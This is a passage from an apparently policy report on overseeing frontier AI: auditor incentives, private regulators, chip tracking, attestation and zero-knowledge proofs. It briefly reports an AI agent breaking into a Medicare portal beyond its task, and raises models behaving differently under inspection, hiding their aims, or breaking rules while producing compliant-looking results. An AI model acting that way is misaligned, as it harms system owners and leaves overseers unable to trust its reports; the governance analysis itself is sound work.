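According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct the Commerce Department's centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Monitoring would not slow developers down, but officials need to measure this trend before they can sensibly limit it.

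### Open weights and new companies

Developers who publish their weights have reason to dislike approval requirements. They could never get approval if it depended on being able to withdraw a model later. A small laboratory may also have no lawyers to argue its case. Under the July definition in FRONTIER, a group could become a frontier developer by adding some training to a published model that was trained with just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A 2025 bill proposed barring open release, like any other deployment, unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme. The penalty was at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

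Nobody can recall published weights, which is also the best argument for checking them before release. The check should measure how much danger a model adds to what people can already get. Guha and colleagues made this point about biological weapons when they found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those a study had obtained from chatbots. If an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking another protects nobody, and an American rule can't stop a foreign company from publishing one. But if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, this standard can let all of them through even though the total increase is large. An agency could guard against that by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its nearest rival.

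Critics also suspect that big companies like licensing because it keeps small ones out. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Guha and colleagues warn that such rules could entrench the leaders. A fixed approval cost would also favour large companies. If approval costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

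Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would let through a dangerous model from a small company. It would be better to exempt models well short of the frontier and have the government pay for the testing, as SAFE's evaluators could allow. The leaked draft also does not entirely fit the suspicion, since it shows a leading developer trying to weaken the government's power to block models. In a comment that Hashim quotes, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Large companies may well want rules that are costly for newcomers and weak against themselves, so lawmakers should check any bill the industry supports for both features.

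### Is 18 months too slow?

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would have been June 2028 even if Congress had passed it in December 2026. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If he is right, the limits on automated research would take effect after the event they are meant to control.

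Supporters can reply that the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, and that an agency with no staff or tests would approve or refuse models more or less at random. This is a good reason to delay the standards, but not everything else. Congress could make the voluntary 30-day access compulsory within weeks, because the executive order already set up a procedure and a test for hacking. Evaluators could start work inside companies before they had a standard to enforce, and would learn things they needed to write one.

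Relying on the emergency power alone for 18 months would carry a different risk. The June order showed what can happen when officials hold such a power without published criteria, so any law that grants it early should specify from the first day what counts as an emergency and how a company can appeal.

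## Outside auditors and licensed private regulators

A new agency with no staff or tests would have to rely on outsiders to examine AI models. Governments already rely on private firms to inspect medical devices, check aircraft designs and audit company accounts. Proposals for AI range from hiring outside experts who would attack a single model to licensing companies that would write binding rules and collect fines.

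### Testing, auditing, certifying and regulating

| Activity | Question it answers | Applied to the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can this model do? | Could the agent break into a website? |
| Auditing | Are the company's claims true, and does it follow the rules it is supposed to follow? | Did OpenAI put its usual safeguards on internal agents? |
| Certifying | Does the company or model meet a stated standard? | Could a company that left the safeguards off get a certificate? |
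| Regulating | What must the company do, and what happens if it doesn't? | Could anyone have ordered OpenAI to add them? |

A developer's best-selling model can pass every test while its internal agents run without safeguards. An auditor could discover and report this, but only a regulator can order the company to change. A certificate matters if customers, courts or officials treat certified companies better than others.

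### A market for regulation

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, explain how private companies could do most of a regulator's work. Both were affiliated with OpenAI at the time. For self-driving cars, their scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
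3. Every carmaker must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the carmaker, perhaps by running its own software on data from the cars, and can fine it.
5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's customers, and can suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator whose customers do badly.

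The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because the government holds them all to the same outcomes. The closest working example is in England and Wales, where a 2007 law created a board that approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers.

Clark and Hadfield claim that one advantage is that officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. This could help with the many businesses that use AI, but it would help little at the frontier, which has only a handful of developers.

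The scheme's claim to legitimacy is that it is meant to cure a democratic deficit by having elected governments choose the outcomes. This is a good argument when the outcome is an accident rate. But if a statute said only that catastrophic risk must be "acceptably low", the private regulators, rather than elected governments, would decide how much danger the public has to accept.

### Ball's voluntary version

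*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar market that developers could choose to enter. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes such schemes. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, but the developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

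Ball defends the protection on the grounds that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison fits a chatbot that corrects a fraudster's spelling, but it is weaker for a model that finds the flaw in a bank's software and writes the attack, because that model supplies the criminal's skill, which a telephone line doesn't do.

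The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so someone harmed by an internal agent like the one in the Medicare portal could still sue. Congress or a state could also limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million of damage.

As with a procurement condition, a company will accept the requirements of a voluntary certificate only if the reward is worth at least what they cost. If the only danger in the safeguard example is misuse by a customer, certification would save the company the $100 million it expects to lose under strict liability, so it would turn down any certificate that required the $200 million safeguard. If the protection covered only accidents causing up to $500 million of damage, a certificate would be worth nothing against a $100 billion accident. No company would seek certification from a body that required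 the safeguard, although other benefits, such as lower legal bills, might persuade a company to accept slightly stricter terms.

Elected lawmakers would also have less control than in the compulsory market. Ball wants the commission to judge applicants only on their technical ability, so the private bodies would decide what counts as careful enough. He suggests lawmakers could add measurable targets later, once there is more evidence about real harms.

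### Four assumptions behind private regulation

Both schemes assume that private bodies know more than officials, that competition improves those bodies, that the government can measure the results, and that it will withdraw licences when the results are bad.

**Knowledge.** Clark and Hadfield note that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They hope that safety researchers will leave AI companies to found regulatory start-ups, and that developers will share data more readily with a private contractor than with a government. Private bodies can find things that companies miss, as METR did when it caught an error in Anthropic's risk report. But a regulator funded by fees would also have far less money than the developers. People who leave AI companies may also still own shares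 in them. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, barring recent industry employees from the regulators' boards and limiting their share of the staff.

**Competition.** Clark and Hadfield concede that competition between private regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. If there were six frontier developers and each regulator needed three customers to cover its costs, the market could support only two regulators. Each would lose a third of its income if one customer left, which would give that customer a lot of influence over its regulator. Competition can also lower standards. When errors forced the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

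**Measurement.** Officials can count car crashes, but catastrophic AI accidents are too rare, which is also the insurers' problem. Suppose each customer of a strict regulator has a 1% chance of a major accident every year, and each customer of a lax regulator has a 2% chance. With three customers each, the chance that a regulator has a clean record after five years is

(1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>,

which is 86% for the strict regulator and 74% for the lax one. A clean record therefore says almost nothing about which regulator is which. The government could count smaller incidents, such as break-ins by agents, but this would favour regulators whose customers don't look for them. It could also test the customers' models itself, much as Clark and Hadfield suggest that officials could try to break into the software of regulated drones. That would work better, but it requires some of the expertise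 that the government was hoping to get from the private sector.

**Withdrawing licences.** American financial rules relied so heavily on credit ratings that officials could not credibly threaten to strip a major agency of its approved status. Ball's scheme could have the same problem. If a private body loses its licence, all of its customers lose their protection from lawsuits. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a lax body that might certify a careless rival. But if four of the five leading developers used the same body, revoking its licence over one company's accident would expose all four to lawsuits, so officials might well hesitate.

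Governments also need a budget to supervise private regulators. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of its checking. Clark and Hadfield want to avoid this kind of self-regulation, but the agency had to supervise the checkers, much as government would under their proposal. One of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 people at manufacturers and reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year.

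A more hopeful case is a programme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a medical device maker. Officials watch some audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The increase shows that companies prefer one audit to five, but not that their devices became safer.

### When the company pays its checker

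Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s, American regulators began to forbid banks from buying bonds with poor ratings, and in the 1970s the agencies started charging borrowers instead of investors. Borrowers needed good ratings to sell their bonds to many investors, and they could choose which agency to pay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to mortgage securities that turned out to be junk. Regulators had also exempted the agencies from liability for inaccurate ratings, so the agencies risked little by giving generous ones.

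A simple condition shows when a checker that cares only about money will tell the truth. Let *b* be the profit it loses by reporting bad news, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *F* what the checker loses if that happens. Honesty pays when

*qF* > *b*.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years unless it writes an unfavorable report. It has $10 million to lose by being honest. If someone re-checks one report in five, the punishment for lying must exceed $50 million to deter it, which may be more than the firm is worth. If the developer can't choose or dismiss its auditor, the auditor loses roughly nothing by being honest, so a much smaller punishment is enough unless the developer pays bribes.

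### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator.

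Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. They put about half in a reformed system, chosen at random, and left the rest in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories in the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
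- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched these back-checks earned more.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked factories in the old system without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' reports with the back-check results.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
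|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported as just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks that found readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, many auditors had apparently invented figures that were within the legal limit but high enough to be believable. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

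Factories in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened to close a factory, or cut off its electricity or water, when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a reading was only slightly too high.

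Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

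### From textile mills to AI models

The result about incentives should apply to AI, because a developer that chooses, pays and can replace its auditor has the same kind of influence over it as a factory in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind. A few large auditors with reputations to protect may behave better than many small ones, but Duflo and colleagues observe that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough. Rules that make auditors change clients, or that threaten to take away their certificates, may not be enough either, since Gujarat had both and most of the soot and dust reports were still suspicious.

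Back-checks would be harder for AI than they were in Gujarat, where two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the numbers. Two teams can repeat a hacking test in much the same way. But if they disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims, there is no instrument to settle it, and if they agree, they may both be wrong. In such cases, paying auditors for matching the back-check could reward them for guessing what the other team would say.

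A product can also behave differently during an inspection. Clark and Hadfield recall that carmakers built cars that detected emissions tests and ran differently during them. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Another difference is that few organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Choosing an auditor at random from only three would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when this learning takes a lot of time.

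Finally, factories cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them. An honest audit of an AI company would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

### Ways to make a checker independent

| Remedy | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns auditors | Developers can't shop for a lenient one | There may be too few good auditors to choose from |
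| Developers pay into a common fund | An auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one customer | The industry can press for low fees and shallow audits |
| Government employees do the audit | They don't need the developer's business | They may lack skills, money or political support |
| An insurer does the audit | It loses money if it misses a danger | It has no reason to care about harm above its policy limit |

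Having a public body assign auditors and paying them from a common fund work best together. If a public body assigns the auditor but the developer still negotiates the fee, the developer can reward leniency. An auditor paid from a common fund still risks losing the customer by being honest if the developer chooses who does the audit. Someone also has to re-check the work, because an auditor could otherwise write the report without doing any tests.

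An audit fund would not be expensive. If six developers each paid in $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million a year to spend on audits and back-checks. Even a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay only 1% of its revenue.

Government audits make the most sense for dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, where the best tests may be secret and a mistake could kill many people. Officials can also act on what they find without waiting for a private body to report it. For routine questions, such as whether a company keeps proper records of its agents' actions, private auditors should be good enough if they are truly independent.

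An insurer that wrote a $50 million policy would pay only 0.05% of the loss from a $100 billion accident, so its inspection can supplement a public audit but can't replace it.

### How much the auditor can see

Even an independent auditor can miss a danger if the company controls the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

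At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. Current practice reaches this level at best, and the proposal treats it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels, which are not yet feasible, would reduce the need for trust further, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

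An auditor who could interview OpenAI's staff and read its internal records might have discovered before the Medicare breach that the agent lacked the usual safeguards. But if the company chose which records to show, the auditor couldn't be sure they were complete.

Companies have good reason to restrict access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. The proposal would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements, or use AI to summarise material that no outsider may see. If the company's own model writes the summary, though, the auditor has to trust the model it is auditing. The company's board would get the full report, and the public could get a shorter version.

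AI companies also change their systems so often that an audit can be out of date within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automatic monitoring would catch smaller changes between reviews.

To keep auditors honest, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limits on moving between audit firms and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This overseer would be modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, that law did not fundamentally change auditors' incentives, and Congress did not adopt mandatory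 rotation. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, which seems more important than its other recommendations. Many of its contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI, and some of these organisations could gain business if the recommendations were adopted.

### Early attempts in the United States

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, resembled Ball's scheme. As introduced, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill failed. One good reason to be cautious about such schemes is that victims lose some of their rights immediately, while nobody yet knows whether certified systems are safer.

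Connecticut plans to start a smaller pilot of independent verification in July 2027. The state could learn more by assigning verifiers to some companies, letting others choose their own, and having a second team re-check both groups. There might be too few companies for a firm conclusion, but large differences between the groups would show. In Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both rely on licensed verifiers before such evidence is available.

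The largest commitment so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, so the accord covers the kind of accident that happened in 2026, including during training.

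The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike a constitution, which sets out who may overrule whom, the accord gives no auditor or official the power to overrule a company.

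The companies agreed on deadlines at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so a company could hire an auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. They also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

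*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a date and no definition of the "critical areas" that companies must monitor. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit that takes three years.

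The promises may still have some force. Once six leading companies hire auditors, a court might consider a rival careless for not doing so, as one did the owner of the tugboats that had no radio. A company that falsely told the public it had passed an audit could also face a suit like California's case against OpenAI.

But each of the six companies will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The companies could fix this without a new law by paying into a common fund and asking the Commerce Department's testing centre to assign the auditors. They could also let a second team repeat some of the tests, and promise to publish the main findings by a fixed date.

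## Building rules into chips, software and AI agents

A computer can run a simple check every time someone starts an AI model, at almost no cost, and block any model that fails. An auditor who visits in March would miss a change the company made to its model in April. But a computer can check only what it can measure, and many laws depend on ideas that are hard to measure, such as permission or reasonable care.

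### From a legal rule to a technical check

Take a law that forbids AI agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission. A technical version of it needs four more links.

| Link | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | An agent must not enter other people's systems without permission | The law may not say what counts as permission |
| Measurable property | The agent connects only to addresses on an approved list | Being on the list is not the same as having permission |
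| Evidence | A separate computer logs every connection | The log may be incomplete |
| Verifier | A program or an inspector compares the log with the list | Nobody looks, or the inspector depends on the company |
| Consequence | The computer blocks the connection, or an official imposes a fine | The company ignores the alarm |

Translating a rule into a measurable property usually loses most of the rule's meaning. The Medicare statistics portal was a public website, so its address might well have been on the approved list for an agent researching medical spending, and the check would have passed while the agent broke in. The same list would block a harmless visit to any site nobody had thought to add. Who should write such specifications is both a political and a technical question.

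Technical tools can record what happened, prove a fact to an outsider or prevent an action. A connection log records events and leaves every decision to people, but it is useful only if someone reads it, as the Medicare case showed. A signed statement from a chip can prove to a distrustful regulator which software is running. A network gateway that refuses connections can prevent an accident, but it can also stop a legitimate action before any person has considered it.

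### Where a chip is and what it is running

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get them into China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares ways for officials to find out where chips are. It favours a system based on "pings", backed by physical inspections. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time *t* limits the chip's distance to

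*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. It gives an inspector a reason to visit. CSET concludes that such a system would generate useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but has significant shortcomings that policymakers have not considered enough.

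The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require checks of this kind on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill and had nothing from Nvidia in writing, so this would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with CSET's assessment.

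The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be location pings or "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The engineers who re-checked factories in Gujarat came without warning, and the bill should probably require the same of its auditors. In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act. Honest buyers could benefit too, since a draft of the bill suggests that better tracking could allow larger shipments to partner countries (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

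*Attestation* can reveal part of what a chip is computing, which location checks can't. As a computer starts, a protected component calculates a fingerprint, or *hash*, of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the list of hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier compares the list with the hashes of software it has approved. A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file. Changing even one of a model's weights gives a different number, and with a common 256-bit hash the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

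Phones and cloud servers already use attestation, and some AI chips support it. It usually takes little extra computing, though someone has to maintain the list of approved software. Attestation shows which software one machine loaded, but not whether that software is safe or what the company's other machines are doing. The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker.

A *hardware-enabled limit* goes further by preventing the chip from doing certain work. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* describes a proposal to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI chips could run only certified agents, much as the iPhone's hardware helps Apple control which apps people can install. Such limits on AI chips are still mostly proposals. Their largest drawback may be the power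 they give to whoever controls them. A mistaken order could switch off computers in many hospitals and factories at once, and foreign customers may not want to buy chips that another government can disable.

### Counting and proving what a company trained

Logs can help officials check the computing thresholds in California and the EU. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

*C* = *nrut*,

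where *n* is the number of chips, *r* the most operations each can do per second, *u* the share of that speed they reach in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. If a developer reports using 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and reaching 40% of that, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If electricity records suggest that 40,000 chips were busy, the run could have used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would put it over California's threshold too. The other 30,000 chips may have been serving customers, so officials would need the chips' own logs to find out.

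Developers already keep training logs, but outsiders can rarely verify them. Even an accurate log gives little information about what the model can do, and Kaplan's account of Claude shows that a very capable model can fall below the threshold.

A proof of training would show that a particular model came from particular data and code. One approach is for the developer to save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier a fingerprint of each copy. The verifier picks some intervals at random and repeats the training between them. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

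1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1% of the intervals in a training record are false and a verifier repeats 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 95%. For a run of 100,000 equal intervals, this would take 0.3% of the original computing, or about $3 million for a $1 billion run. If only one interval in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%. The verifier also needs the data and weights, and has to allow for small rounding differences between chips.

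Cryptography might let developers prove that a model complies with regulation without handing over its training data. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of research on such proofs. They remained a research topic in 2026, and officials could not use them to determine whether a model had learned something dangerous from accurately described data.

### Tested models, digital permits and named agents

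A test result is useful only if people are using the model that the tester examined. They can check this if the tester puts the model's fingerprint in the report. Any laboratory could do this now, and the main drawback is having to test again after each change. But a fingerprint of the weights stays the same if the company removes a filter around the model or connects it to new tools, so the fingerprint should also cover the instructions, safeguards and tools. The Medicare agent, for example, was missing safeguards.

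A *machine-readable permit* links a test result to a particular use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human aims, effects on third parties, human control and quality of records. A system would have to reach the threshold on every score, so excellent records could not make up for a missing off switch. The permit would state what the system may do, under which conditions and until when, and would include a fingerprint of the evidence. Officials could revoke it after an accident or a change in the system.

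Saparning's formula also shows how easily errors can arise when a rule is turned into code. The risk score measures the probability and severity of harm, yet the formula approves a system only if its score is at or above the threshold. As written, it could reject a system because its risk is too low. Saparning presumably means a scale on which higher scores are safer. The mistake would be easy to correct, but a computer would apply the formula as written. The proposal reports no pilot. A fingerprint of the evidence can show that nobody has altered a test report, but it can't show whether the test was sound.

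When an agent acts on someone else's computer, the computer's owner may not know whom to contact. An *agent identifier* is a signed label that says which company is responsible for an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could also certify that the agent passed a minimum test of whether it obeys the law, and that government agents could refuse to deal with agents without an identifier. If OpenAI's agent had carried an identifier, Services Australia could have learned from its own records whose agent it was. But someone there would still have had to notice the break-in, and an agent that is breaking the rules can't be relied on to identify itself.

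An *activity record* lists what an agent did and which instructions it received. Many companies keep these records, but they contain users' private information and, as OpenAI found, can be expensive to search. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) explains that investigators need the whole record, not just the result, because an agent can break rules and still produce an outcome that looks compliant.

| Tool | State in late 2026 | Main cost | What it leaves unknown |
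|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location check | Technically feasible, with a mandate before Congress | Servers and inspections | What the chip is computing |
| Attestation | Common on phones and servers | Keeping the approved list current | Whether approved software is safe |
| Start-up limits on AI chips | Mostly proposals | Wrongful shutdowns, lost trust | What a licensed user is doing |
| Training logs | Companies keep them, outsiders rarely check | Access and inspectors | What the model can do |
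| Proofs of training | Research | Repeated training or heavy cryptography | Whether the data was harmful |
| Tests tied to a fingerprint | Practical now | Retesting after changes | Dangers that the test missed |
| Machine-readable permits | Proposals | Officials to issue and revoke them | Whether conditions have changed since the test |
| Agent identifiers | Early, without a common standard | Registration, less anonymity | What the agent will do |
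| Activity records | Common inside companies | Storage, searching, loss of privacy | Anything outside the recorded system |

### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Developers don't want to show outsiders their weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to you again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers she has good reason to believe you, but she still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

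*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for software. Model checking can prove that a system follows a rule in every situation it can reach, whereas a test covers only some of them. (The "model" here is a description of the system, not an AI model.) One example is a program that tries to connect to another computer, under the rule that it must not wait forever. It waits for up to 63 time steps, then up to 127, then up to 255, and gives up after the third attempt.

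To prove this, the owner could publish a number for each situation the program can be in, such as the most waiting steps that remain. The number starts at no more than 63 + 127 + 255 = 445 and must fall with every step of waiting, so the waiting has to end. To keep the program secret, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the program but prevents the owner from replacing it later. The owner then proves that no step of the hidden program breaks this rule.

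With the faster of two methods, the proof took about a minute to produce and ten seconds to check. For a model of DHCP, which gives computers their network addresses, the proof took 15 to 20 minutes or more to produce and about two minutes to check. Within two hours, the slower method could handle systems with about 4,000 possible states, and the faster one about 2 million. The faster method works only if simple linear arithmetic can describe the system, and nobody can describe a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights that way. The technique is more likely to be useful for small programs around a model, such as one that must hand a blocked task back to a person.

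The published numbers can also reveal secrets. In this example, a rival would learn that the program gives up after at most 445 steps. Berrang and colleagues leave open the general problem of preventing such leaks. They also point out that failing to produce a proof doesn't mean the system breaks the rule.

Neural networks are larger, so researchers usually try to prove only that a particular answer came from a particular secret network. *TeleSparse* cuts the memory needed for such proofs by 67% and the time by 46% on an image model, with an accuracy loss of about 1%. In *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI*, Polyhedra, which sells the technology, describes proofs for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models much smaller than frontier models. Proofs like these could stop a company from passing a test with one model and serving customers another. They don't show that the answers are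 safe, because a harmful answer from the approved model would come with an equally valid proof.

Berrang and Giacobbe, of the University of Birmingham, also lead a project on privacy-preserving safety verification with Yang Zhang of CISPA, a German research centre for information security. It is one of six projects on AI and society within *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. The project addresses cases where a regulator may need to verify a system that its owner has good reason to keep secret. The 2026 results make real progress on this problem for small systems, but do not yet provide a way to inspect a frontier model.

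### A hospital permit from test to expiry

In a hypothetical example, a health regulator lets hospitals use AI to look for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays if the AI finds at least 95% of them and raises a false alarm on no more than 10% of healthy scans. A radiologist must still read every scan.

1. An independent laboratory tests a model on 1,000 scans that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that don't. The model finds 970 of the collapsed lungs and raises 60 false alarms.
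2. The laboratory calculates a fingerprint of the model, its settings and its supporting software. The regulator signs a one-year permit that contains the fingerprint, the name of the hospital and the conditions of use.
3. Whenever the hospital starts the system, its server attests to what it has loaded. A small program compares the fingerprint with the permit, then checks the signature, the expiry date and a list of revoked permits.
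4. If everything matches, the system starts. The hospital records its answers alongside the radiologists' diagnoses.
5. In June the vendor sends an update. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the new version won't start until the laboratory has tested it and the regulator has issued a new permit.

Although the computer makes the comparisons, people make most of the important decisions. They chose the 95% threshold, which determines how many missed cases are acceptable, and they limited false alarms, because otherwise a program that flagged every scan would get a perfect score. The sample size also matters. If the program finds 970 of 1,000 cases, its true detection rate is likely to be at least about 96%, but if it finds 97 of 100, the regulator can be confident only that the rate is above about 92%. Saparning would require this lower bound to reach 95% in safety-critical uses, so the smaller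 test would fail.

The permit can also stay valid when it shouldn't. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, the model may become less accurate while its fingerprint stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions fail, but a start-up check covers only the assumptions someone thought to include. A doctor who compares the system's answers with later diagnoses has a better chance of noticing the drop in accuracy.

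The automatic rule can also delay a needed correction. If the June update fixes a fault that made the model miss small collapses, the hospital has to keep using the worse version until the retest. An official should be able to approve an urgent correction for, say, two weeks, and should have to record the reason.

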